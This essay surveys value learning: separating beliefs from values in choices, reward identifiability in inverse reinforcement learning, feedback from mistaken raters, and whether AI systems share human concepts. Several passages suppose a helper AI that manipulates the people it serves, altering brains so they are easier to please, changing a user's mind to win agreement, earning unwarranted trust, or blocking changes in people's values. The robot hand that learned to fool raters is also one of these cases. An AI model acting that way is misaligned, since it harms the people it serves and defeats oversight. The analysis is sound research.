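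A helper with a better forecast needs to know which stakes the person has. Suppose the chance of illness is really 0.4. At Alice's stakes of 2 for illness and 1 for health, hours arranged for illness are worth 0.8 and hours arranged for health are worth 0.6, so the helper should arrange them for illness. At stakes of 1.5 and 1.5, the values are 0.6 and 0.9, so the helper should arrange them for health.

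The general rule appears in Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*. If beliefs p and utilities u predict someone's choices, then so do any other beliefs q that give every state some probability, together with the utilities

c(s) + k × (p(s)/q(s)) × u(s),

where k is any positive number and the c(s) are any constants, one for each state s. The constants leave even more open than the example does. One of them could be −100 for every outcome in which the friend is ill, and no choice about free hours would change. Such choices say what an hour is worth to Alice if her friend falls ill, but not how much she minds the illness.

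Economists have known about the problem since the early days of decision theory. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) illustrates it with a political expert who expects a candidate to win, but regards that victory as such a disaster that no payoff would matter afterwards. The expert will bet on the other candidate, and anyone who infers the expert's forecast from those bets will get it backwards.

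Knowing the latents can help here. Two agents who make the same predictions about the observables also give a natural latent the same probabilities. If Bob knows that he and Alice both put the chance of illness at 1/2, he can infer from her choices that the ratio of her stakes is 2 to 1. But the theorems assume that the two agents make the same predictions, and Alice's choices can't confirm that they do. That assumption is false when the helper forecasts better than Alice, and better forecasts are one of the main reasons to want a helper.

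Two other solutions require evidence or assumptions from outside Alice's choices. One is to ask her what she would choose if the chance of illness were exactly 1/2. The question stipulates her belief, so her answer reveals the stakes, and her real choices then reveal her real belief. But she never faces this choice, and Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices in this way.

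Tsakas uses only real bets, along with a second event that the person doesn't care about. In his example, a woman's husband is paralyzed and may recover. The value of money to her depends on whether he does, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal her beliefs. He is in a drug trial, and she knows that he has a one-half chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Suppose she bets on whether he got the drug, and the bet pays out only if he recovers. Money is then worth the same to her whichever side wins, so the bet reveals how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers. Suppose that probability is 3/5, and a similar bet that pays out only if he doesn't recover gives 1/3. If x is her probability that he recovers, then 3/5 × x + 1/3 × (1 − x) must equal 1/2, so x = 5/8.

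This works if she doesn't care about the drug itself once she knows whether her husband has recovered. That assumption is reasonable, but it is about her values, and the observer has to make it before inferring any of them.

### What preferences over gambles determine

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if someone's preferences over all gambles with known probabilities meet a few consistency conditions, then some utility function represents those preferences. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

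The proof suggests a procedure for measuring utilities, which assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. In the earlier example, Alice's threshold of 1/3 means that an anxious friend has a utility of 1/3, where a sad friend has 0 and a cheerful friend has 1.

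This procedure avoids all three difficulties, but only by assumption. It lets the person rank gambles over the stranger's happiness, even if the person can't affect that happiness. It specifies the probabilities, so beliefs can't be mistaken for values. And it assumes the person's preferences are consistent and takes them at face value, which excludes the perverse Alice who wants her friend to be sad.

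It also requires a great deal of work from the person. Twenty yes-or-no latents have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, each with its own value. Setting the zero point and the unit fixes two of these values, leaving 1,048,574 to find. At one question a minute, day and night, this would take just under two years.

If the person's values add up across the 20 latents, each latent needs only one weight. One weight can serve as the unit, provided its sign is known, which leaves 19 to determine. Allowing each pair of latents to interact adds 190 numbers, for a total of 209. Some interactions certainly matter to people, who may value a friend's good mood much less if a lie caused it.

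The difference between 19 and a million is a fact about the shape of the evaluation, which a list of latents doesn't supply. Abram Demski makes a related point in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both beliefs and utilities from choices, requires a person to rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including many nonsensical ones that nobody could ever face as real options.

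### What each kind of data leaves open

Researchers in reward learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from human data, have worked out what more realistic evidence leaves undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterize the reward functions that remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. They assume finitely many states and actions, an environment that the learner knows and the person fully observes, and a correct model of how the person produces the data. The reward may depend on the current state, the action, and the next state.

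| What the learner sees | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfect optimizer that sometimes takes each of the best actions | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and redistribution among the possible results of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of behavior | Only the reward for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of events | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and the reward for steps that can never occur |
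| Preferences over gambles on complete courses of events | The same, and also the unit |

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. This is like paying people to enter a room and charging them when they leave. Over the whole future, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state whatever the person does, so they never affect which action is best. A helper that only has to act can ignore them, but they could mislead an observer who reads the rewards as a list of what the person values, because the person would seem to enjoy entering the room.

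*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same result for expert behavior, which determines the reward except for a state-dependent potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions, and adds that the data also don't determine the rewards for anything that has zero probability under the person's behavior. How much Alice values the stranger's happiness is similarly undetermined, because her behavior never tests it.

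Redistributing reward among the possible results of an action is more dangerous. Suppose a certain joke leaves the friend cheerful or sad with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for cheerful and −5 for sad average 2.5, and so do rewards of −5 for cheerful and 10 for sad. Alice's behavior in this environment cannot distinguish the two pairs. But if the helper finds a way to tell the joke that cheers the friend nine times out of ten, the average becomes 8.5 under the first pair and −3.5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment, the average reward can be any number.

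The theorem requires that the reward for a resulting state can differ by action. If rewards can depend only on the current state, or on the current state and the action, this kind of redistribution is no longer possible. Knowing the latents may help for this reason. Someone who knows that Alice cares about her friend's mood, and not about which joke produced it, has to find only one value for each mood. Comparing two jokes with different odds of success can then reveal information about those values that a single joke cannot.

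*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns, in a review of research on how people travel, that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints when the model omits a relevant part of the state.

Inconsistency in a person's choices can show how much more they value one option than another. The usual assumption is that the odds of choosing one course of events over another are e^(βd), where d is the difference in value and β is a positive number that measures how reliably the person chooses what they value more. If β is 1 and Alice chooses a visit over a phone call 88% of the time, the visit is worth about 2 more to her. If she always chose the visit, we would learn only that it is worth more, not how much more. But this calculation relies on knowing β. If β were −1, the same 88% would show that the visit is worth about 2 less, and Alice would tend to choose what she values less.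 The assumption that β is positive rules this out, and no number of comparisons can replace that assumption.

These methods have worked despite incomplete identification. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behavior, describes an application to Google Maps. It inferred what travelers care about from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The recommended routes resemble the ones in the data, so reward functions that fit the data equally well will mostly lead to the same recommendations.

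Another response is to give up on a single answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take after its circumstances change, given what its past behavior leaves uncertain about its world model.

### Feedback from people with mistaken beliefs

People who rate an outcome rate what they believe happened. In one early experiment, people watching a video of a robot hand sometimes thought it was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and their approval taught it to stay there. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the approval to what the person believed, so that the system learns that grasping the ball is good. They ask when this recovers the person's values completely, under these assumptions:

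- The environment has finitely many states and actions and runs for a fixed number of steps.
- The value of a course of events is a weighted sum of finitely many features.
- The learner knows the features, and how strongly each is present in every possible course of events.
- The learner knows how strongly the person believes each feature to be present in everything the person sees.
- The person gives an exact number for each of these things, using the same weights but the believed strengths.
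- The learner may also know in advance that the weights satisfy certain linear equations.

Only the weights are unknown. Lang and Forré consider changes in the weights that leave all the person's ratings the same, and prove that the only thing left open is how these changes affect the value of real courses of events. Nothing is left open if none of these changes affects the value of anything that could really happen. This is true, in particular, if the feature strengths of every possible course of events are a linear combination of the strengths the person believed the rated items had.

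One example concerns a child's taste in stories. The four features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Four suitably different stories, rated −3, 1, 0 and 4, are enough to find the weights −2, 2, 1 and −1.

In another example, a programmer rates pieces of code, and one piece contains a security flaw that the programmer doesn't notice. The flaw doesn't affect any rating, so its weight could be anything, and a learner could conclude that flaws are good. Adding a piece of code in which the programmer does notice the flaw fixes this. It works even if the programmer still misses the flaw in the first piece, because the learner knows about that mistake.

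The method needs the condition about linear combinations to reach latents that choices would otherwise miss. The person's ratings have to cover every feature they care about, at least in their beliefs. The method doesn't solve the other two problems, but assumes that the learner knows the person's beliefs and the ratings directly express their values.

However, the learner can use features that differ from the person's. Lang and Forré's second theorem requires that some linear translation turn the learner's features into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. If the ratings also fit only one set of values in the learner's own model, the learner recovers the right values without anyone having to find the translation.

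This result comes closest so far to getting from matching latents to a known evaluation. In the example of the friend's mood, it is easy to make the translation of what happened linear. If Bob has a separate feature for each of the six voices, "cheerful" is the sum of two of those features. The theorems about natural latents don't cover the other half, the translation of what Alice mistakenly believes.

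Lang and Forré also point out that a model with a single feature called "goodness" trivially satisfies all the definitions, but anyone who knows how strongly that feature is present already knows the person's values. Their approach is useful only if the features are easier to know than the values, and a concept like honesty may not be.

### What people assume about one another

People often judge correctly what others want, even though they can observe only behavior. The impossibility results apply to people too, so they must be relying on something besides behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Demski likewise concludes that an AI system might succeed if people could encode this prior knowledge in it.

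Such assumptions help separate goals from mistakes. Even the weak assumption that people usually don't act against their own goals excludes the sign-flipped account. Armstrong and Mindermann view favorably an approach that starts by assuming a person is noisily rational, then adjusts the planner to fit the person's systematic errors.

People who agree on whether someone wants an outcome or wants to avoid it can still disagree about the details of that person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects what people say about their own values. Shared assumptions can therefore rule out that Alice secretly wants her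 friend to suffer without determining whether a rash promise she made was a mistake or reflected what she cares about.

### Predicting values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that behavior doesn't have to cover everything. He has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but is highly confident that this person would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The cousin need never have shown any attitude to scorpions. It is enough that they value their health and know what scorpions do.

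On this view, people value most things as means to other things, and their beliefs about causes connect the two. The value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x.

Suppose someone values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccination reduces their chance of flu from 40% to 10%. The expected value is −4 without the vaccination and −1 with it, so the impact of the vaccination is 3. If the person believes they are immune anyway, the impact is 0. An observer who knows these values and beliefs can calculate the impact without ever seeing the person choose whether to get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx thinks the same reasoning predicts how people would feel about catastrophes that have never happened.

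This partly closes the gap for latents that choices don't affect. It covers everything that matters to people because of its consequences, which is probably most of what they have an opinion about, but it doesn't cover r(o), the intrinsic part. If Alice cares about the stranger's happiness for its own sake, and the stranger will never affect anything else in her life, then w₂ doesn't reflect an impact on anything else. An observer can guess that someone who is kind to friends also wishes strangers well, but that guess generalizes from observations of one or more people to a new case, and doesn't follow from the structure of the person's values.

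The method also requires knowing the beliefs that connect means to ends, so it can't separate beliefs from values. It raises a question that de Font-Reaulx leaves open. Someone may value smoking only because they wrongly believe it is harmless. A helper could know both the belief and the value and still not know whether to buy the cigarettes.

### Evidence from brains and introspection

An observer could also look at how a person arrives at a choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a woman playing poker has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat. Her opponent is playing very confidently, and she keeps betting. She may want the money and be judging her odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and be judging from the opponent's confidence that she will lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead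 to the same bet. If an observer could see that the procedure in her head calculates her probability of winning from the cards, and that she bets when it is above one half, the first explanation would look right.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the symbols in the procedure mean what they seem to mean. Recovering the latents would help with this, because it could show that some quantity in her brain tracks the chance of winning. But the procedure contains a rule for betting and no separate statement of a goal, so an observer could still describe her as someone who wants to lose and always does the wrong thing. Evidence from the brain can distinguish her goals from her mistakes only when combined with some view about which part of the brain counts as the goal.

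Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, its learned estimate of how good things are. If that is right, an observer might find a representation of the stranger's happiness with a positive value attached, although nothing Alice does depends on it. This would be evidence about w₂ that her choices can't provide. But her brain may not have assigned the stranger any value if she has never thought of the stranger.

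Alice could also say that she wishes the stranger well. Introspection is neither complete nor fully reliable, as *The Pointers Problem* concedes, but it can reveal latents that her other choices don't, and she can report her beliefs as easily as her values. But speech is also behavior, and a perverse Alice who wanted the stranger to suffer would say the same words. Her testimony can fill in w₂ and separate her beliefs from her stakes only if the listener already assumes that she is trying to tell the truth and is reasonably good at it.

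## The case that values depend on features peculiar to human minds

The friend's mood was easy to recover because it showed in the friend's face and voice. Whether a joke is funny depends on the listener as well as the joke, and a mind that never laughs may have no use for distinguishing funny jokes from unfunny ones. If much of what people value is like this, the difficulty begins with recovering the inputs to the evaluation, before working out how good each one is.

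### From electrons to "easy to understand"

Yudkowsky made this argument in a 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, in which Wentworth had taken him to expect alien ontologies. Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate. He said that concepts that serve only to predict the natural world will probably overlap with ours, and that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expected concepts about actions, and about what an environment lets an agent do, to differ more, and reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them, to differ most.

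Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". How easy an explanation is depends on how much effort a human brain has to make, though people talk as if easiness were a property of the explanation itself. An AI system may have nothing like effort, so it might lack the concept entirely rather than have the same concept with a different boundary. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, or only by whether it can predict them. Yudkowsky allowed that "easy to understand" might be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI system, but he considered human values heavily reflective. He thought most people don't notice this because they project the boundaries of their concepts onto the world.

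Other commenters looked for clearer examples. One counted "appealing" as reflective, but not "apple", "gluon" or "marriage". Another disagreed about marriage. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while someone who gives more weight to the law would say they had. A simpler argument that values are reflective was that people care about whether they are happy or in pain, and about having some control over their own futures. By contrast, if a robot only wants there to be less blue in the universe, its goal involves the robot itself only if the robot is blue.

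Goals can also affect which concepts a mind forms about its surroundings, which is the middle of Yudkowsky's gradient. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems playing a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. Both see the whole grid, can flip one pixel at a time, and must keep their programs short. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the edge and black in the middle. The first system will probably learn to distinguish top from bottom, and the second to distinguish edge from middle.

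Both distinctions come from the scoring, and neither summarizes anything about the starting grid. If the starting colors are independent coin flips, the top half carries no information about the bottom half, so the only natural latent over the two halves is a constant.

A defender of natural abstraction replied that minds with different goals should still converge, provided that their goals and environment require fairly general capabilities. A game with 36 pixels requires very little general capability. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful as their science advanced. This reply is a good answer for concepts that help with many tasks, but it's less convincing for "easy to understand", which a very capable mind might need only when it deals with people.

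### Awe, laughter and approval

Simon Skade made a version of this argument about emotions, and expected Yudkowsky to agree with most of it. Skade thinks that concepts such as "chair", "temperature" and "covalent bond" are probably natural in some sense, but that many things people value are natural only relative to a human mind design. Awe and laughter are complicated products of evolution, and minds that have emotions at all may be a small fraction of possible minds. People also have built-in machinery for modeling one another. An AI system without it might eventually form a concept of awe, but probably not one that captured how awe feels.

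Skade expects the gap to widen as AI systems become smarter than people. In the nineteenth century, people sorted symptoms into rough categories of disease. A mind with a detailed model of the immune system could explain the same symptoms without those categories. Similarly, a better theory of the brain might replace "awe" with a dozen mechanisms. Someone who values awe would then have to say which of those mechanisms they care about, and they may never have had a view on that.

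Approval can also be part of a concept. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, suggests that the brain groups things that seem similar, and that it compares them partly by valence, its signal of how good or bad a thought seems. Valence matters a great deal for "pest", "contamination", "flourishing" and "cult", but hardly at all for "bird", since a person can love sparrows and dislike hummingbirds. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Two people who feel differently about religion may use the same word for two different concepts.

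Byrnes thinks it's useful for brains to group things partly by how good they are, because brains model the world mainly to make decisions. But this makes the groups harder to recover. Suppose two recordings show the same tight-knit group of believers. If Alice calls such a group a cult only when she dislikes it, you can't tell from either recording whether she would call this one a cult. Her concept fails redundancy over the two recordings, although it might satisfy redundancy over observables that also include her reactions.

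### Too many natural abstractions

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, has the opposite worry. People use different concepts to talk about one another in different contexts, and they call more than one of these concepts "human values". If none of them is natural, an AI system may not share any of them. But if one is natural, Steiner thinks it just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they might even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then narrow down the candidates, but not to a single one.

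This is consistent with the theorem that two natural latents over the same observables are isomorphic, because the candidates can be natural over different observables. Alice's calendars for March and April may both show that she puts work ahead of her family, while two long interviews with her may both show that she thinks her family matters more. Each pair of observables could have its own natural latent, and Bob could recover both without learning which of them is what Alice values.

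A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* made a similar point about thermostats. A thermostat might "want" its sensor to be at the set temperature, or the room, or the whole world. When it breaks, we could say that it has changed its mind or that it would want someone to repair it. The commenter concluded that describing a thermostat's ontology is partly interpretation, and that a superintelligent AI system would have the same difficulty with us. People give much more evidence than thermostats do, for example by saying what they want and objecting when someone misreads them. But additional evidence can also add candidates, as Alice's calendars and interviews show.

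*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural when efficient learning algorithms favor it more strongly and when it is simpler to represent in an efficient model of the world. The most natural concept of human values might be a minimal model of what the candidate concepts have in common. Many learners would arrive at this model, and most of the richer models would imply it.

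Commenters objected that this minimal model isn't what people want an AI system to optimize, and asked what it was for. The post's author answered that optimizing it would be "existentially safe", but gave no argument. Suppose the calendars and the interviews agree only that Alice wants her family to be healthy. A system that pursued only this common core would give up all her time with her family for a tiny improvement in their health. Such omissions are safe only if the core includes everything people couldn't bear to lose, and finding what several models share doesn't ensure that.

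### Do evaluative concepts have a pattern that outsiders can see?

In an older philosophical version of this dispute, John McDowell questioned in 1981 whether we can always separate an evaluative concept into a feature of the world that exists regardless of what anyone values and an attitude toward that feature. The acts that people call cruel, for example, may have nothing in common that someone could see without sharing the evaluative outlook. An outsider given a long list of cruel acts, all described in neutral terms, might then be unable to identify new ones. Recovering a person's latents first and attaching an evaluation to them afterwards assumes that the feature and the attitude can be separated.

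This idea is known as the shapelessness thesis. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen points out that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. McDowell showed that the thesis is compatible with supervenience, the principle that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. That doesn't establish whether the thesis is true, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature.

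Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to such views in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They argued that people learn words like "cruel" and "wrong" from finitely many examples and then apply them to new cases, so there must be some pattern in the examples for them to learn. They also argued that shapelessness violates the platitude that whether a word applies to something depends on what that thing is like. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012) offers a limited defense of shapelessness against this charge.

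The two natural latent conditions help clarify the issue. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of act. Two are cruel (taunting a rival and ignoring a grieving friend) and two are not (teasing a close friend and leaving a stranger alone). Two witnesses each report which of the four kinds they saw.

- "Cruel" satisfies redundancy, because either report reveals whether the act was cruel. It does so even if the two cruel kinds have nothing else in common, since redundancy requires only that some function from reports to verdicts exists, and that function can be a bare list.
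- "Cruel" fails mediation. If the act is known to be cruel, the chance that both witnesses report taunting is 1/2, whereas independence would make it 1/4.

The first theorem requires only redundancy, so any latent that mediates between the reports determines whether the act was cruel. Even a shapeless concept is recoverable in that sense. But there are over a million ways to sort 20 kinds of act into two groups, and a mind that distinguishes all 20 has no reason of its own to pick out the group that people call cruel. If McDowell is right, an outsider who memorized the correct group still couldn't tell whether a twenty-first kind belonged in it. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, some rule covers the twenty-first kind too, but a rule that humans learn easily might be very hard for a mind with different starting assumptions to learn.

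Redundancy is harder to satisfy when each observable contains only some of the relevant information. Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe someone who hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person decides it was right after learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then returns to the first judgment after learning that many more people died as a result. Neither the broken promise nor the rescue would have been enough on its own to know the final verdict. "Wrong" is redundant here only over observables that each include all the relevant facts, and there can be many of these in morally difficult cases.

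Väyrynen argues that none of this is special to values. Ordinary psychological concepts such as pain and belief may also cover things that have no physical similarity in common. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* made a similar point about chairs. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats look very different, but one person can sit on each of them. An outsider would find this pattern much more easily after learning something about human bodies. That suggests an outsider could also learn "cruel" by studying the people who use the word.

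### Predicting people requires knowing what they are like

This gives the best reply to the whole line of argument. Suppose we write a valued feature as

V = g(W, θ),

where W describes the world apart from human minds, and θ describes human minds, including their sense of humor, their emotions and what they find difficult. An AI system may have no sense of humor, but the human sense of humor affects a great deal of what people do. A mind that wants to predict people therefore has reason to represent θ, whatever its own mind is like.

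For example, suppose jokes are either wordplay or slapstick, and people find only one kind funny. Then W is the kind of joke, θ is the kind that people find funny, and V is whether the two match. If each kind is equally likely to be the funny one, two recordings of a joke reveal W but leave a 50% chance that the joke is funny. Funniness therefore fails redundancy over the recordings, as the reflective argument predicts.

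Suppose that each person laughs at a funny joke with probability 0.7 and at an unfunny one with probability 0.3, independently of everyone else given θ. Comedians tell wordplay jokes to two audiences of 100 people each. An observer who guesses θ from whether more than half of one audience laughs will be wrong only about 2 times in 100,000. Since either audience reveals θ almost without error, and the two audiences are independent given θ, θ is very nearly a natural latent over them, and any latent that mediates between them must very nearly determine θ. Even a mind that has never laughed can then work out V if it knows both W and θ.

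Several commenters replying to Yudkowsky make this argument without the mathematics. One expects efficient models of anything closely tied to human behavior to include human values as fairly explicit variables, because predicting people as if they pursue goals takes little computation. Such models might even include the values people would arrive at after more thought. The commenter compares this to predicting students' mistakes on a math problem, which is easier for someone who knows the correct answer. Wentworth replied a year and a half after Yudkowsky's comment and agreed, without much confidence, that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that models humans.

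The argument that θ will be an explicit variable depends on limited computing power, which real systems have. In the same discussion, Wentworth described an imaginary AI system that models the whole world in terms of quantum fields and could predict every laugh without using the concept of humor. The theorem would still apply, so the system's latents would determine θ if they mediated between the audiences. But nothing in the system would need to correspond to θ in a form that anyone could find.

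The reply also covers only the parts of θ that affect behavior in more than one place. Two audiences can reveal a sense of humor that most people share, but one person's unusual sense of humor can be revealed only if it shows in two parts of that person's life. If how awe feels has no effect on what people do or say, or on anything else observable, the theorem gives no reason to expect another mind to represent it. Skade may have had this in mind, but failing to represent how awe feels is a much smaller gap than lacking the whole concept.

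### Representing a standard and using it

When people call an explanation easy to understand, they usually mean that it is easy for them. Suppose Alice asks Bob for an easy explanation, and he also judges ease by his own mind. He might give her a formal proof of ten thousand lines that he can follow in a second, even if he knows that she has no hope of following it. In the notation above, he has used g(W, θ_B), where θ_B describes his own mind, instead of g(W, θ), where θ describes hers.

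The mistake is easy to correct if Bob's goal explicitly refers to Alice's mind, but learning about θ doesn't give him that goal. *Abstractions are not Natural* mentions that people needed years of study to understand the dance honeybees use to show where flowers are. The biologists who can read the dance don't use it to look for nectar. Wentworth likewise expects an AI system to use reflective concepts very differently from people, even if it has them to help it predict people, but still thinks such concepts could help with alignment as long as nobody expects the system to care about them automatically.

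Wentworth also doubts that the first uses of powerful AI would need many reflective concepts, and would want a strong AI system mainly for hard science and engineering, such as running uploaded humans, which are simulations of particular people's brains. This suggests that some useful tasks avoid the problem, but it doesn't make human values any less reflective.

### When people's minds can change

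Bob may be able to change θ as well as discover it. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* stresses that people are part of the same physical world as an AI system, so the system can modify any part of them, including the parts that determine what they value. If Bob maximizes g(W, θ) and θ means whatever people's minds are like at the time, he may be able to raise his score by changing people. Since he could always leave θ alone, his best score from choosing both W and θ is at least as high as his best score from choosing W alone, leaving aside any resources or effort this takes.

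Suppose people now value an evening with friends at 10, an evening in front of a screen at 2, and an evening playing music together at 5. Bob can arrange visits from friends, at a cost of 4. He can alter people's brains so that they value screens at 10, at a cost of 1. Or he can teach people to play instruments, at a cost of 4, after which they come to love playing together and value it at 12.

| Option | Score if θ is fixed at its present value | Score if θ follows people as they change |
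|---|---|---|
| Arrange visits | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Alter brains to enjoy screens | 2 − 1 = 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Teach music | 5 − 4 = 1 | 12 − 4 = 8 |

If θ follows people as they change, Bob alters their brains. If he fixes θ at its present value, θ₀, he arranges visits, and he can no longer raise his score just by making people easier to please. But he also sees no difference between teaching people music and altering their brains, since both score 1, while most people would see a very large difference.

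Another problem with fixing θ is that a helper that judges everything by θ₀ has a reason to stop people from changing their minds if their new values would lead them to act against the old ones. One of the commenters who discussed marriage noted how quickly arguments about whether two men could be married had faded. A helper that had fixed θ a few decades earlier would still be applying the standards of that time.

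Even with θ fixed, Bob can still care about what future people feel, because people's minds are among the things people value. θ₀ may assign value to people enjoying their evenings, however they spend them. In that case, altering people to enjoy screens also scores well by present standards, unless θ₀ counts the alteration itself as bad. Most people would object to the alteration, but Bob will take this into account only if he has recovered that objection too.

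Prediction can't settle whether Alice's values refer to θ or to θ₀. Until someone's mind changes, the two are equal in every case Bob observes, so his evidence fits both. Past changes in people's values can show him how θ tends to move, but not whether Alice wants him to follow it. He could ask her, but he would then be relying on her answer rather than on having matched her latents.

An intermediate option is to judge outcomes by the values that people would reach through changes they approve of. This would allow the music lessons and rule out the brain alterations. The commenter who expected predictive models to include people's future values gave the example of watching a young cousin grow up and having some idea of what the cousin will come to care about. Another commenter doubted that this could work in unfamiliar circumstances, because neither what people think they want nor what they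 would endorse if they were more enlightened is coherent enough to cover them. Once an AI system affects almost everything people experience, it would also be hard to work out how their values would have developed without it. People approve of learning from a good teacher and object to manipulation, but they may have no settled view about a teacher who can persuade them of anything.

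## The case that translating latents is the wrong target

In Abram Demski's view, a helper could match every variable in a person's model with one of its own and still be wrong to act on the match. Replying to Wentworth's original post, Demski argued that nobody should impose a way of matching two models from outside, because the person also has preferences about how to handle a mismatch. Even if exactly one correspondence exists, the person may not want the helper to use it.

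### Depression, from both sides

People usually talk about depression as a hidden condition that causes its symptoms. Many psychologists think there is no single condition, only a set of symptoms that strongly reinforce one another. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski imagines that people want to get rid of depression but can't keep all the links between the symptoms in mind. The AI system in his example models all of these links but has no variable for depression.

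The theorems may not help with depression. If every combination of symptoms occurs in somebody, depression is not an exact natural latent over the symptoms, so Alice has no guarantee of finding it in Bob's model. Similarly, mood is not an exact natural latent when a person's voice can suggest the wrong mood.

Bob has two tempting options, both bad. He could try to convince people that their depression is cured, or he could use their model to decide what to do and give up the advantage of his own. For example, if he used a model that treats insomnia as merely a symptom, he would have little reason to treat it first, even if better sleep would relieve everything else.

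Wentworth suggested treating the two ontologies as languages, finding the most faithful translation, and having the system serve the translated values. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, and a system that always uses the best one available will then use a bad one. Demski would prefer the system to fail gracefully, and to do so because of its goal rather than an extra rule.

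Alice can't follow Bob's model, but she can watch what he does, learn how he works, and form beliefs about whether he is trying to fool her. Having a concept doesn't commit her to thinking that she is the best judge of when it applies. Demski compares her position to meeting a practicing psychiatrist who also has a philosophy degree, a doctorate in psychology, and a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. You might trust this person's judgment of how depressed someone is far more than your own.

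Demski's criterion requires Alice to believe that Bob's estimate of the latent is robustly correlated with its true value, not just with her own estimate. Suppose Alice thinks that her judgments about whether a friend is depressed are right 70% of the time, and that Bob's are right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to hers. She should then expect Bob to agree with her only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A helper that repeated her judgments would always agree with her, but she would expect it to be right only 70% of the time. Rewarding agreement favors that helper over Bob. It also gives a helper a reason to change Alice's mind about her friend instead of treating the friend.

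The "true value" here belongs to a variable in Alice's model, and depression may not exist outside that model. Demski concludes that, since hidden variables may not objectively exist, it is up to people to say what would count as a more accurate model of them. On this view, an AI system should pursue people's values using models that, "according to human beliefs, track the things we care about well". Someone replying to the post, apparently Wentworth, singled out this idea for praise and said that any solution probably has to use it at some level.

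The obvious weakness is that Bob could win Alice's trust without deserving it. Demski treats manipulation as a further problem, and discusses a proposal, probably from Stuart Armstrong, to have the helper plan with a model that leaves out the ways it could manipulate people. Someone would have to decide what counts as manipulation. The altered model could also lead to strange plans. If the helper must not manipulate Sally, it will plan as if she were immune to its persuasion. If Ben is in the same room and just as easy to persuade, the helper would expect the two of them to react differently to the same words, though they would react identically.

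### Why the prior has to come with the values

Demski also objects that applying a correspondence leaves the helper using its own probabilities rather than Alice's. If Alice were a perfect reasoner, the best action by her own judgment would be the one that maximizes E_A[u | do(a)], where the subscript marks her probabilities. A helper that translates her evaluation into its own model maximizes E_B[u_B | do(a)] instead. Demski's example is an AI system that believes the moon is made of blue cheese. If Alice doesn't trust that belief, she has reason to distrust the system's plans, even if it has her utility function exactly right and translates "moon" and "cheese" perfectly.

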